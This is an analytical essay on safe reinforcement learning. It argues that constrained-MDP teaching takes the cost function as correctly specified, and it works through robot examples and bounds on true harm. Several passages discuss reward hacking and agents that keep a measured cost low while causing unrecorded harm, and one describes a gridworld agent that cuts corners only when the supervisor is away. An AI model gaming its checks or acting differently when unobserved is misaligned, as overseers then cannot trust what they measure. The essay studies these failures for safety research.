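# The assumption of a correctly specified cost function in safe reinforcement learning teaching

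## Constrained Markov decision processes and where the cost signal comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do. For example, a warehouse robot should move many parcels without running into the people who work there. Researchers usually express such a limit as a second number, the cost, and cap its total. The algorithm then searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the total cost under the cap.

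Textbooks and courses mostly teach the algorithms and take the cost function as given. In practice someone has to write it, and it can go wrong in the same ways as a reward function. The agent may find behaviour that keeps the measured cost low but still causes harm, the sensor may misread, or the designer may forget a harm. Keeping the cost under its limit doesn't protect against these failures, because the limit applies only to the measured cost.

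### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* introduces the basic model with a robot that collects drink cans. The robot's state is its situation at a given moment, here a high or low battery. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to base and recharge. The reward is the number of cans it collects. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

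Suppose that with a high battery the robot can either search, which brings in 3 cans and drains the battery, or wait, which brings in 1 can and leaves the battery high. With a low battery it has to recharge, which takes one step and earns nothing. Later rewards usually count for less, so a can that arrives t steps from now counts as γᵗ cans, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The sum of these discounted rewards is the return, and where chance plays a part, the goal is to maximise its average, the expected return. With γ = 0.9 and a high battery at the start, a robot that searches whenever its battery is high has a return of 3 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 + 0 + …, or about 15.8. A robot that always waits has a return of 10, so the robot should search if only cans matter.

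### The constrained problem

Now suppose that searching takes the robot along a busy corridor, where its bumper registers one contact per search. That gives a second signal, the training cost c, equal to 1 when the robot searches and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with at least one such cost and a budget d for each. Write R(π) for the expected return of policy π, and C(π) for the same discounted sum with c in place of the reward r:

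R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The problem is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d. A policy that meets this constraint is feasible. The formalism comes from Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

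With a cost budget of 4, the robot cannot always search, because that policy has a cost of about 5.3. Always waiting has zero cost but leaves many cans uncollected. The best policy is randomized. When the battery is high, it searches with probability 5/8 and otherwise waits. This policy earns a reward of 14.4 at a cost of exactly 4, while no feasible deterministic policy earns more than 10. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but adding a single constraint can leave no deterministic policy optimal. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this with its own two-state example.

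### Occupancy measures

There is another way to describe a policy, which makes the structure of the problem much easier to see. The occupancy measure x(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. For the coin-tossing robot they are 0.40 for searching, 0.24 for waiting and 0.36 for recharging. Both returns follow from these shares by multiplication and addition:

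(1 − γ) R(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)  and  (1 − γ) C(π) = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

For the robot, this gives (3 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.24) / 0.1 = 14.4 cans and 0.40 / 0.1 = 4 contacts. Both expressions are linear in x, so blending the occupancy measures of two policies blends their returns in the same proportion. The robot's best policy is a blend of 76% "always search" and 24% "always wait", measured in occupancy. The identity holds for any function of state and action, including one that nobody has written down.

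Linearity also turns a small CMDP with known dynamics into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that software solves reliably. The program has to treat the factor (1 − γ) consistently. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) includes the factor in the definition of x but drops it from the formulas for the returns, so its program compares a share of time with a budget for a total. With the robot's numbers, the left side of the constraint could never exceed 0.53, so the limit of 4 would rule out nothing. The course notes *Linear programming formulation* avoid this problem by leaving the factor out throughout.

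### Lagrangian training

A linear program needs the transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. For large problems, where the policy is a neural network, the usual method puts a price on the cost instead. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and training costs.
2. Estimate the total training cost C from the record.
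3. Change the price to λ + η(C − d), where η is a small step size, or to zero if the result is negative.
4. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined reward r − λc.

With a multiplier of 2, a step size of 0.1, a measured cost of 12 and a budget of 8, the new multiplier is 2 + 0.1 × (12 − 8) = 2.4. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation", and one of its exercises gives two policies that show its effect. The first has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. With the same budget and a starting multiplier of 2, the first policy has the higher penalized return, 66 to 60. Three updates raise the multiplier to 3.2, and the second policy then leads, 54 to 51.6. Because the second policy's cost is under budget, the multiplier starts to fall. After two more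 updates it is 2.6, and the first policy leads again.

This simplified example shows a known weakness of Lagrangian training. According to the textbook, training can oscillate, and the policy may violate the constraint while the multiplier is still adjusting. The multiplier's updates also depend on the implementation. The code for *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step, so the first step depends only on the sign of the violation. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier would go from 2 to 2.1 whether the cost was 4 over budget or 400.

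The method is attractive because step 4 can use any algorithm for unconstrained MDPs, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains. The same paper adds that the method converges to the optimal policy given infinite data. That claim needs some care because, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues in general, the correct Lagrange multiplier does not by itself determine the correct policy. For the can-collecting robot, the correct multiplier is 1.1, and at that value always searching, always waiting and tossing the weighted coin all have the same combined return of 10. Only the coin toss uses the budget exactly and collects the most cans that the budget allows.

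Even so, the Lagrangian method limits cost fairly well in experiments. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. Across its 18 constrained tasks, adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, cut the average cost above the budget to under 3% of plain PPO's. It also cut the reward by about three quarters.

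### From harm to budget

All of these results concern c, whereas the designer wants to limit the true harm h, such as bruised shins, broken property, or a frightened visitor. Its discounted total H(π) is defined just as for c and is linear in the same occupancy measure. But h appears in none of the four training steps, so a feasible policy can do more harm than the designer would accept.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost records hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, rather than harm itself. In their account, making a system safe means reducing harm, which in practice means avoiding hazards. They also report the objection that constrained learning only moves the specification problem from the reward to the cost. At least six human choices separate the harm from the algorithm, and each can introduce its own error.

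| Choice | One answer for the can robot | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | Injury to people in the corridor | Omission: a smashed vase costs nothing |
| Which variable stands for it | Contact with the robot's body | Poor proxy: someone jumps aside and falls, with no contact |
| Which sensor reads it | The front bumper | Misreading: a knock from the side goes unrecorded |
| How readings become c | 1 for a step with contact, otherwise 0 | Wrong scale: a graze counts as much as a collision |
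| How c adds up | Expected discounted sum | Wrong aggregation: a rare pile-up disappears in the average |
| What d is | 4 | Wrong limit: nobody has worked out how much injury 4 represents |

In the first constrained level of Safety Gym's navigation task, the robot can hit a vase without incurring any cost. Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, keeps this arrangement, and in its *Task Example* the line of code that creates the vase also marks it as unconstrained. This omission is deliberate and documented, but in a real building it would more likely be an oversight, and the training curves would look the same in either case.

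*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) uses speed as a proxy for danger in one set of tasks, assigning a cost of 1 whenever the robot's speed exceeds a limit. For robots that move on a plane, the formula uses only the horizontal components of velocity, so a hard fall adds no cost by itself. Speed is a sensible proxy for some harms, since a faster robot hits harder, but a slow robot can still crush a hand.

Simulated benchmarks largely skip the question of what sensors can detect, because the simulator stores the position of every object. A physical robot must rely on sensors for this information. In MASA's *Labels, Costs, and Infos*, a tutorial for a safe-learning toolkit, one function turns the observation into labels, and a second turns the labels into a cost. The cost therefore cannot reflect a harm that leaves no trace in the observation, however carefully someone writes the second function.

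Designers can convert readings into a cost in many ways. *CRAX* (2026), a more recent benchmark, assigns a fixed cost of 1 for breaking a speed limit but a cost that grows with height when a robot rises above a threshold. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page lists three formulas for a single vase: a fixed cost for contact, a cost proportional to how far the vase has moved, and a cost proportional to its speed once that passes a threshold. The second level of the navigation task uses only the contact and speed costs. Someone who cares where the vase ends up would want the distance cost too, because without it a vase that the robot has pushed across the room adds no further cost once it comes to rest.

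Adding up the costs is also a choice, though the CMDP definition treats it as given. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common forms of constraint. Some limit an expected total, one limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest require safety at every step with probability 1. These forms are not interchangeable. For example, an expected total of 25 could mean 25 contacts in every episode, or 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Discounting also distorts the total by giving less weight to later costs. With γ = 0.9, a contact at step 50 counts for about half a percent of a contact at the start.

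Researchers disagree about what a sum of costs measures. Ray and colleagues defend their measure of safety during training partly by arguing that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal risk. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that such a sum treats a few severe events like many mild ones, and they propose counting how many unsafe steps occur in a row. The objection seems right when costs are only 0 or 1, because the sum then measures risk only if every flagged step is about equally bad. But their measure relies on the same flags, so errors in the flags affect it too.

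Ray and colleagues describe the budget as "a human-selected hyperparameter", which the designer fixes before training, and they use 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses 20 on Safety Gym tasks. Either number is fine for comparing algorithms, but neither comes from an estimate of how much harm is tolerable, and *CRAX* offers the limit as a way to adjust the difficulty of the task. Outside a benchmark, the designer may not know what budget to set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) treat both the cost c and the budget d as unknown because real safety requirements are often subjective and hard to state. They also warn that the dangerous error is a learned cost that is too low on average, because it makes an unsafe policy appear feasible.

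## How textbooks, courses and surveys present the cost function

Authors who teach safe reinforcement learning write little about the choices involved in turning a harm into a cost function and a budget. Most introduce the cost as part of the definition of a CMDP and move on to the algorithms, though some explain at length elsewhere how a reward function can go wrong.

### A textbook that teaches both subjects

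The earlier example of two policies and a rising multiplier comes from Ghoshana Bista's open textbook on deep reinforcement learning (2026). The book is a good place to look for a warning about wrong costs because it teaches both constraints (Chapter 18) and reward hacking (Chapters 19 and 24). Reward hacking is the form of specification gaming in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

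Bista first explains why penalties can fail. An agent that receives a reward of −100 for every collision may still collide if it expects to gain more reward elsewhere by colliding, if the designer has set the penalty on the wrong scale, or if the agent estimates future reward poorly. Bista says constraints separate "what we want" from "what must not happen." Bista then formally defines a CMDP, describing c_i simply as the i-th cost. Bista does not discuss who writes this function or how anyone would check it, although a cost can be on the wrong scale just as a penalty can.

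In the chapter's main example, three drones provide wireless coverage, and the learning algorithm receives four costs, each equal to 1 whenever a reading crosses a threshold. The first column of this table gives Bista's conditions. The other two add the harm that each cost presumably stands for and a case that it misses.

| The cost is 1 when | Harm it presumably stands for | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
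| Urgent traffic takes longer than 6 ms | Late control messages | A delay of 600 ms costs no more than one of 7 ms |
| Battery charge is below 15% | A drone falls out of the sky | In a strong headwind, 20% may not be enough to get home |
| Two drones are closer than a minimum distance | A mid-air collision | A drone hits a building or a person |
| Interference exceeds a maximum | Other users lose their connection | Interference stays just under the maximum all day |

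The gap in the third row is the most serious. At the start of the chapter, Bista gives flying too close to obstacles as an example of unacceptable drone behaviour, but none of the four costs depends on the distance to an obstacle. The list may be deliberately incomplete, since Bista says the cost vector "includes" these four. Still, a student who programmed exactly these costs could train a drone that flies into a wall while staying within every budget.

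A numerical example then shows how much the choice of action depends on the cost estimates. A drone in a congested area can fly to the busiest spot, hover where it is, or go to its charger. Bista scores each action by its reward advantage minus 4 times its latency-cost advantage, where an advantage is the extra reward or cost an action brings compared with what the policy would expect in that state. The busy spot scores 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4, hovering scores 2.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.0, and the charger scores 0.7 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.7. Bista marks hovering as the selected action and the charger as a fallback, even though the charger scores higher. If the latency monitor missed most of the delay at the busy spot, so that the cost advantage there came out as 0.4, the score would rise to 5.2 − 4 × 0.4 = 3.6, and the action with the worst latency would move from last place to first.

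In Bista's example, a second safeguard would still reject that flight. It uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter then blocks or alters actions that would reduce the safety margin too quickly. But someone has to write that formula too, or fit it to data, and Bista warns in chapter 24 that a learned barrier may be overconfident outside the conditions in its training data.

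Bista's Section 18.17 lists six limitations of constrained learning. Lagrangian training can violate constraints before it converges, and a safety filter sometimes finds no permissible action. Safer policies may perform worse. An inaccurate dynamics model weakens the filter, and safety among several agents remains an open problem. Finally, deployed systems need monitoring and fallback policies, because conditions change and unusual cases occur. Most of these limitations concern the difficulty of meeting a constraint or the performance lost in meeting it. The last is closest to the problem of a misspecified cost function, since monitoring might catch a harm that the function missed, but Bista does not mention that a policy could perfectly satisfy the wrong constraint.

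Bista is much more suspicious of the reward in chapter 19, on training language models from human feedback. The chapter begins, "Classical reinforcement learning assumes that a reward function is given." Bista then explains that nobody can write a simple formula for a helpful answer and a poor formula invites reward hacking. Yet the same paragraph lists constraint violation, alongside energy and latency, among the measurable quantities engineers can use to build a reward. Bista later tells readers never to evaluate a system only with the reward model that trained it. Chapter 18 has no similar rule for costs, and most of its safety metrics come from the training cost or the safety filter's behaviour.

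A link between the two subjects would fit best in chapter 24, a guide to common failures. Section 24.3 describes reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. Two of the section's five examples involve quantities that chapter 18 constrains. A network controller raises throughput by violating its latency constraints, and a drone earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. In both examples the flaw is in the reward, and the latency limit or the battery gauge reveals the problem. Bista does not consider a controller that keeps the latency reading low while users still wait.

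Bista's warning in the same section to keep rewards, metrics and constraints apart suggests why. Bista describes a reward as a training signal and a metric as a claim about evaluation, but writes that "A constraint is a non-negotiable requirement." The distinction is useful for designing experiments. In a CMDP, however, the learning algorithm receives c rather than the requirement that nobody should get hurt. It changes the policy in response to c, so c is a training signal too.

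Bista's debugging tools depend on the same assumption. One short program searches for episodes that combine a high reward with high latency, heavy packet loss or at least one safety violation. If an agent has learned to do harm without triggering the violation counter, the check for safety violations will miss it.

The chapter ends with an invented case in which a learned policy routes a company's network traffic. The policy earns a reward of 18.7, against 14.2 for the existing controller. But its 95th-percentile latency, the delay that only the slowest 5% of measurements exceed, is 31.8 milliseconds, against 19.5. A safety filter intervenes 38 times and lowers this to 24.6, still above the agreed limit. Bista concludes that the reward gives too little weight to the slowest traffic, and recommends retraining with a stronger latency constraint. That may well be right, but the figures would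 also fit a filter that enforces a different limit from the agreed one, perhaps on average latency. Bista does not raise that possibility.

A few short passages come nearer to questioning the cost. In chapter 18, Bista notes that an agent trained on recorded data can learn an unsafe policy if safety labels are missing. Chapter 24 adds that a filter may enforce one constraint while increasing another risk. The final chapter discusses agents that learn from verifiers, such as unit tests, simulators or human judges, and proposes that they maximise

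E[V] − λ E[U] − β E[C]

Here V is the verifier's score, U is the uncertainty in that score, C is the constraint cost, and λ and β are weights. Bista calls it an open problem to learn from verifiers without exploiting their "blind spots", and counts control barrier functions among the verifiers, which implies that an agent can game at least one kind of safety check. But the formula reduces the verifier's score where it is uncertain and uses the constraint cost without adjustment. The book therefore contains nearly all the premises needed to argue that a cost can be gamed, but Bista does not make that argument.

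### A lecture and three surveys

University courses have less room for such questions. *Lecture 10* of Poupart's (2025) reinforcement learning course at the University of Waterloo covers constrained learning in 14 slides. Its diagram shows the environment sending the agent a state, a reward and a row of costs, as if the costs, like the state, were facts about the world. The examples are a car that should arrive quickly with a low probability of collision, a network that should carry as much traffic as possible with low latency, and a robot that should take a short path around obstacles.

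Poupart describes the model behind these signals as unknown, meaning that the agent must try actions to learn which ones incur a cost. This is different from a cost that may be wrong, because the agent could learn to predict c perfectly without learning anything about the true harm h.

Poupart then sorts constraints into six types and spends most of the remaining slides on training a policy when the constraint limits an expected total. The suggested reading includes the Safety Gym paper by Ray and colleagues, who do raise the problem of specifying the cost.

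The survey by Wachi and colleagues is entirely about how to formulate a safe learning problem, which they treat as the step before choosing an algorithm. Each of their seven formulations begins with a "given constraint tuple", which typically contains a threshold, either a cost function or a set of unsafe states, and sometimes a discount factor. They advise readers to choose a formulation according to how strict the safety requirement is. Formulation would be the natural place to ask whether the cost is right, but they do not discuss how to decide which states are unsafe.

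This affects what the paper's technical terms mean. A table records whether each algorithm guarantees safety during training, after training or both, and safety here means satisfying the given constraint. The paper also proves that one formulation is a "conservative approximation" of another, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state can't exceed the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. If a policy spends an average of 0.1 steps per episode in unsafe states, it enters one in at most 10% of episodes. The result is correct and useful, but it compares two constraints that rely on the same list of unsafe states. If the designer left the top of a staircase off the list, a robot driving over the edge doesn't count towards either constraint.

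Kushwaha and colleagues describe cost functions as "encoding the aspects of the task we want to constrain". They call reward specification and alignment "complementary" to safe reinforcement learning, and suggest combining learned rewards with constraints so that agents "both seek correct objectives and stay safe". On this view, the reward is the part that may be wrong, and the constraints keep the agent safe even if it is.

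They come closer to questioning the cost when they discuss teams of agents. A designer may want to split the team's cost into a separate cost for each robot, so that each can learn without knowing what all the others are doing. They point out that this does not always work, because a collision depends on the positions of two robots together. Two robots may each move at a permitted speed through a permitted area and still run into each other, so an agent can satisfy its own cost while causing harm. In their view, designing individual costs that provably match the safety of the team is a hard problem. But they judge those individual costs against the cost for the whole team, which they take as given.

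*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) raises the most direct doubts about cost design. It organises the field around five questions, about policies, training data, applications, benchmarks and future challenges. Under benchmarks, it urges researchers to pay more attention to how they design costs. Its main concern is strictness, since a loose cost function may fail to keep the agent safe and an overly conservative one may ruin its performance. Its example of excessive caution is a constraint bound of zero or less, which concerns the budget d, not the cost function c. Adjusting the budget can't correct a cost that measures the wrong thing. If the cost counts only contacts recorded by a front bumper, lowering the limit on those contacts still leaves knocks from the side uncounted.

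In their section on open challenges, Gu and colleagues go further. They write that safe learning relies on people to state the safety objectives, and that the field commonly underestimates what happens when people misstate them, deliberately or by accident. This comes close to rejecting the usual assumption that the cost function is correctly specified. However, their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to make racist remarks, and they then discuss malicious users and people whose preferences conflict. They do not return to the case of an engineer who leaves out a harm by accident.

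The same survey covers a benchmark that could have illustrated the point. AI Safety Gridworlds, which Leike and colleagues published in 2017, is a set of small tasks on a grid. In one of them, a supervisor is present half the time and punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. Gu and colleagues explain that the agent receives no punishment when the supervisor is absent, and present the tasks as tests for safe learning algorithms, but they leave out the purpose of this task. Leike and colleagues also scored the agent with a hidden measure that penalises the shortcut whether or not the supervisor is present. An agent that takes the shortcut only when unsupervised is therefore never punished, but scores poorly on the hidden measure.

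Gu and colleagues also collect several definitions of safety, one of which does not allow for the possibility that the cost is wrong. In that definition, which they attribute to Hans and colleagues, people label the states of the environment as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe one. If someone has labelled a dangerous state as safe, the agent can enter it any number of times and still count as safe.

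### Reasons for trusting the cost function

Few of these authors defend the assumption, but Singha (2026) states it openly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The paper proposes giving less weight to a reward wherever the agent's value estimates disagree or human raters disagree. Singha argues that constraints alone do not prevent reward hacking, since an agent can satisfy all of them and still exploit a bad reward. Singha then assumes that any safety constraints are "well-specified", and notes that Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used constrained algorithm, relies on the same assumption.

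Yet Singha's own definition of reward hacking applies to costs without much change. In the paper, hacking occurs when the reward that the agent receives for some state and action is far higher than the true reward. Suppose the received reward is −c and the true reward is −h. The condition −c(s, a) ≫ −h(s, a) then becomes

c(s, a) ≪ h(s, a)

The danger arises wherever the training cost is far below the true harm. The definition applies whether the designer calls the signal a reward or a cost.

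Singha's remedy would carry over less easily. It assumes that errors in the reward tend to occur where there is disagreement. That is plausible for a question on which raters differ, such as how close a robot may come to a person. But if every rater forgot about the vase, they would all agree, and the method would not make the robot more cautious.

History may partly explain the assumption. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accidents into three groups by their source. In the first, which includes negative side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective. In the second, the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often, so the agent has limited supervision. In the third, the formal objective is correct, but the agent behaves badly because it has too little data or an inadequate model. This last group includes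 safe exploration, the problem of avoiding damage while learning. Ray, Achiam and Amodei then built Safety Gym to measure progress on safe exploration, and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as its standard formalism.

The assumption is reasonable in research on exploration, because a scientist testing whether an algorithm can learn without breaking a rule should hold the rule fixed. It becomes a problem when someone uses the same formalism to make a real robot safe. The cost function is then part of the designer's specification, so a mistake in it belongs with the wrong objectives in the 2016 classification. A textbook that introduces the CMDP as a general framework for safety has moved from the first use to the second and should make that clear to students.

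Ray and colleagues also argue for constraints on practical grounds. With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess before training how much reward to subtract for each collision. If the guess is too low, the agent accepts too many collisions, and if it is too high, the agent may learn to do nothing useful. With a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable level of cost, and training finds the corresponding penalty.

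In the can-collecting robot example, a small change in the guessed penalty can completely change the best policy. With a penalty of 1 can per contact, the robot does best by always searching, which exceeds the budget of 4, but with a penalty of 1.2 it does best by always waiting. No fixed penalty makes it prefer the randomised policy that uses the budget exactly.

Constraints therefore let designers express some goals that a fixed reward can't, as the proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* implies. But the cost function in a constraint can still be wrong. If the robot's bumper misses every second contact, the policy of always searching has a measured cost of about 2.6, although its real cost is 5.3. Training will then choose that policy, because it collects the most cans and its measured cost is within the limit.

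Another reason for trusting costs, and sometimes a very good one, is that some of them are simple physical quantities. Suppose a service agreement requires a 95th-percentile latency of at most 6 milliseconds. A cost of 1 for every measurement above 6 milliseconds, with a limit of 0.05 on its undiscounted average, expresses exactly that requirement. The agreement defines failure in terms of latency, so there is hardly any gap between the cost and what the operator promised. Limits on voltage or motor torque can work much the same way if the engineers who set them understood the equipment.

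Most harms are harder to measure directly. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a limit on the dose of a drug at each step, intended to prevent severe side effects. The controller sets the dose, and a pump can record it precisely. But the side effects also depend on the patient's weight, kidneys and other medicines, and they occur in the patient's body, where the controller may have no sensor.

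Software can measure even simple quantities incorrectly. Bista's list of simulator bugs includes measuring latency before the agent acts but computing the reward afterwards, and calculating throughput from the data users tried to send instead of the data that arrived. Bista also warns that stale readings make a policy react late to congestion. These warnings appear under simulators and observations, but they would all apply to a latency cost too. An agent trained against a faulty latency measurement could satisfy its constraint while the network got slower.

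It may also be easier to write several separate costs than one reward that balances everything. Kushwaha and colleagues say that the constrained formulation "cleanly separates objectives and safety", and Bista argues that a single number can't cleanly express limits on collisions, latency, battery charge and interference at once. With separate costs, nobody has to decide how many delayed messages are as bad as one mid-air collision. Errors are also easier to find, because an engineer can compare a graph of recorded collisions with the repair log, whereas a combined reward doesn't show collisions separately. For the same reason, Bista tells readers to plot the parts of a reward separately when they suspect reward hacking.

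But separation doesn't help a designer notice that a cost is missing from the list. Each of the four drone costs is clear and easy to check, yet the list still omits the obstacle. Each cost also needs its own sensor, scale and budget, so a designer who replaces one reward with four costs has more decisions to make, even if each is simpler.

Some safe-learning researchers reject the assumption. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, argue that the safety cost may be unknown in practice. They also argue that safety can depend on the history of an episode as well as the current state and action, because the state often leaves out relevant information. For example, a machine that has been running hot for an hour may be close to failure, even if it is no hotter now than one that has just warmed up. A cost that depends only on the current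 temperature and action gives both machines the same value, however carefully someone chooses the numbers. Li, Ruan and Geng, discussed in the previous section, also treat both the cost and the budget as unknown.

It is therefore hard to dismiss the objection, which Ray and colleagues report, that constraints only move the specification problem. The objection is almost true of Lagrangian training, because each policy update treats the cost as one term of a reward. Everything that Bista and others teach about badly chosen reward terms then applies to the cost.

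The constraint does let the algorithm set the weight λ, so the designer doesn't have to. This helps when the designer has chosen the right cost but does not know how heavily to weigh it. When the cost is wrong, adjusting λ can make the policy worse. If a policy does serious harm that c does not record, its measured cost may be below the limit, and the algorithm then lowers λ, which gives the reward more relative weight.

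## What a satisfied constraint guarantees when the cost function is wrong

A policy that satisfies its constraint keeps the expected training cost C(π) within the budget d. The true harm H(π) it can still do depends on where the cost function is wrong and how much time the policy spends there.

### How far harm can exceed the budget

Both totals are sums over the same occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. Subtracting C(π) from H(π) and rearranging gives

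H(π) = C(π) + [ Σ x(s, a) (h(s, a) − c(s, a)) ] / (1 − γ)

Expected true harm is therefore the expected training cost plus an error term. This term weights the error in each state and action by the time the policy spends there, so a mistake about a room the robot never enters adds nothing. The formula requires that h and c use the same unit and that harm depend only on the current state and action. If a machine fails after an hour of running hot, the designer would first have to add the time it has run hot to the state.

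We can apply the formula to the can-collecting robot, whose faulty bumper misses every second contact. Searching therefore has an average training cost of 0.5 but a true harm of 1. A robot that always searches when it can spends about 53% of its discounted time searching, so with γ = 0.9 the error term is 0.53 × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.9), or about 2.6. Adding the measured cost, also about 2.6, gives a true total of about 5.3.

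Designers rarely know the error exactly, but they may be able to put a limit on it. Suppose h exceeds c by at most e in every state and action. The occupancy shares add up to 1, so the average error is also at most e, and every feasible policy satisfies

H(π) ≤ d + e / (1 − γ)

For the faulty bumper, e is 0.5 and the bound is 4 + 0.5 / 0.1 = 9. The actual harm is lower because the cost is correct while the robot is recharging, which takes up almost half its time.

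This guarantee is useful when e, the largest per-step gap between the specified cost c and the true harm h, is small. With γ = 0.99, an error of at most 0.01 per step adds at most 1 to the bound on total discounted harm. If the designer has left out a hazard, so that c is 0 where h is 1, then e is 1 and the extra term can reach 100. If harm never exceeds 1 per step, total discounted harm cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so a bound of 100 plus the cost limit d gives the designer no new information.

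### A choice between three routes

Training can lead a policy to the worst case, even though this may seem unlikely because the policy would have to spend nearly all its time where the cost is wrong. A single decision is enough to show how. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between three routes. Route A is longer and harms nobody. Route B cuts through a crowded hall, where the robot bumps into someone and its bumper records the contact. Route C crosses a laboratory, where vibration from the wheels ruins an experiment and no sensor detects it.

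| Route | Reward | Training cost c | True harm h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the long way round | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, through the hall | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| C, through the laboratory | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The budget is 0.2, and with only one decision there is nothing to discount. The best policy depends on what the designer limits.

| Limit | Best policy | Reward | Training cost | True harm | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
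| None | Always B | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| Training cost at most 0.2 | B 20%, C 80% | 9.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| True harm at most 0.2 | A 80%, B 20% | 6.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |

The constraint on training cost cuts the recorded cost by 80% and the reward by only 8%, but it leaves the true harm unchanged because the robot has replaced most of its collisions with ruined experiments. In the formula, the harm of 1.0 consists of 0.2 in training cost and 0.8 in error.

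The multiplier is misleading too. It measures how much reward the robot would gain per extra unit of budget. With the training cost, the robot gives up only 1 unit of reward when it moves a trip from B to C, so safety seems to require little sacrifice. When the constraint limits true harm, the robot has to move that trip to A and gives up 4. A low multiplier can mean that a safe alternative is nearly as good or that the cost function omits a harmful alternative, and nothing in the training record distinguishes the two cases.

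Checking the cost function before training might not reveal the problem. Without a constraint, the robot always takes route B, where c and h agree. A designer who compared the bumper's records with the actual injuries on those trips would find no error. The constraint then sends 80% of the trips through the laboratory, where the cost is wrong every time. The designer therefore has to repeat the check on the trained policy, using a measure of harm other than c.

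A constraint can even increase total harm. Suppose the ruined experiment counts as 2 units of harm instead of 1. Without a constraint, the robot still takes route B and does 1.0 unit of harm. With the budget of 0.2, it does 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 units, because each trip rerouted from the hall to the laboratory replaces one unit of recorded harm with two unrecorded units.

### Tightening the budget

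A designer who distrusts the cost function can increase the harm by lowering the budget. In the last example, a budget of 0 means the robot can no longer use route B and always takes C, which raises the harm from 1.8 to 2.0.

Lowering the budget can compensate for some errors in the cost function. If the cost is at least a fixed fraction α of the harm in every state and action, then C(π) is at least αH(π), and a feasible policy causes at most d/α units of harm. The faulty bumper records half of the contacts, so α is 1/2. Cutting the budget from 4 to 2 brings the true number of contacts back to 4, and the robot returns to its original best policy, which collects 14.4 cans. If a hazard has no cost, α is 0 and no budget guarantees a limit on the harm.

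The same limitation applies to methods that forbid violations outright. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) calls a system safe if it never enters a given unsafe set. If that set doesn't include the laboratory, even a perfect filter will let the robot drive through the laboratory on every trip.

### Charging for unchecked routes

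Another remedy is to treat a route as harmful until someone has checked it. The designer gives route C a provisional cost of 1. The best policy is then to take A on 80% of trips and B on 20%, which has a reward of 6.8 and a true harm of 0.2. This also works if the ruined experiment counts as a harm of 2, because the robot no longer takes route C.

The guarantee follows from the same formula. If the provisional cost is at least as high as the true harm everywhere, the error term can't be positive, so H(π) ≤ d. The guarantee can fail if the provisional cost is too low. If route C earned 11 and caused 2 units of harm, for example, a provisional cost of 1 would make C more attractive than B. The robot would use C on 20% of trips and cause 0.4 units of harm, twice the budget.

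Caution loses a lot of reward when the unchecked route turns out to be harmless. The robot could have mixed B and C for a reward of 9.2, so the provisional charge lowers its reward by 2.4 per trip. That figure also helps to decide whether a check is worthwhile. If there is an even chance that the laboratory contains nothing fragile, a check gains an average of 1.2 per trip, so a check that uses 24 units of reward recovers them, on average, after 20 trips.

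To use this method, the designer has to record whether each zero in the cost function means "checked and harmless" or "not checked", because an ordinary cost function stores both as 0.

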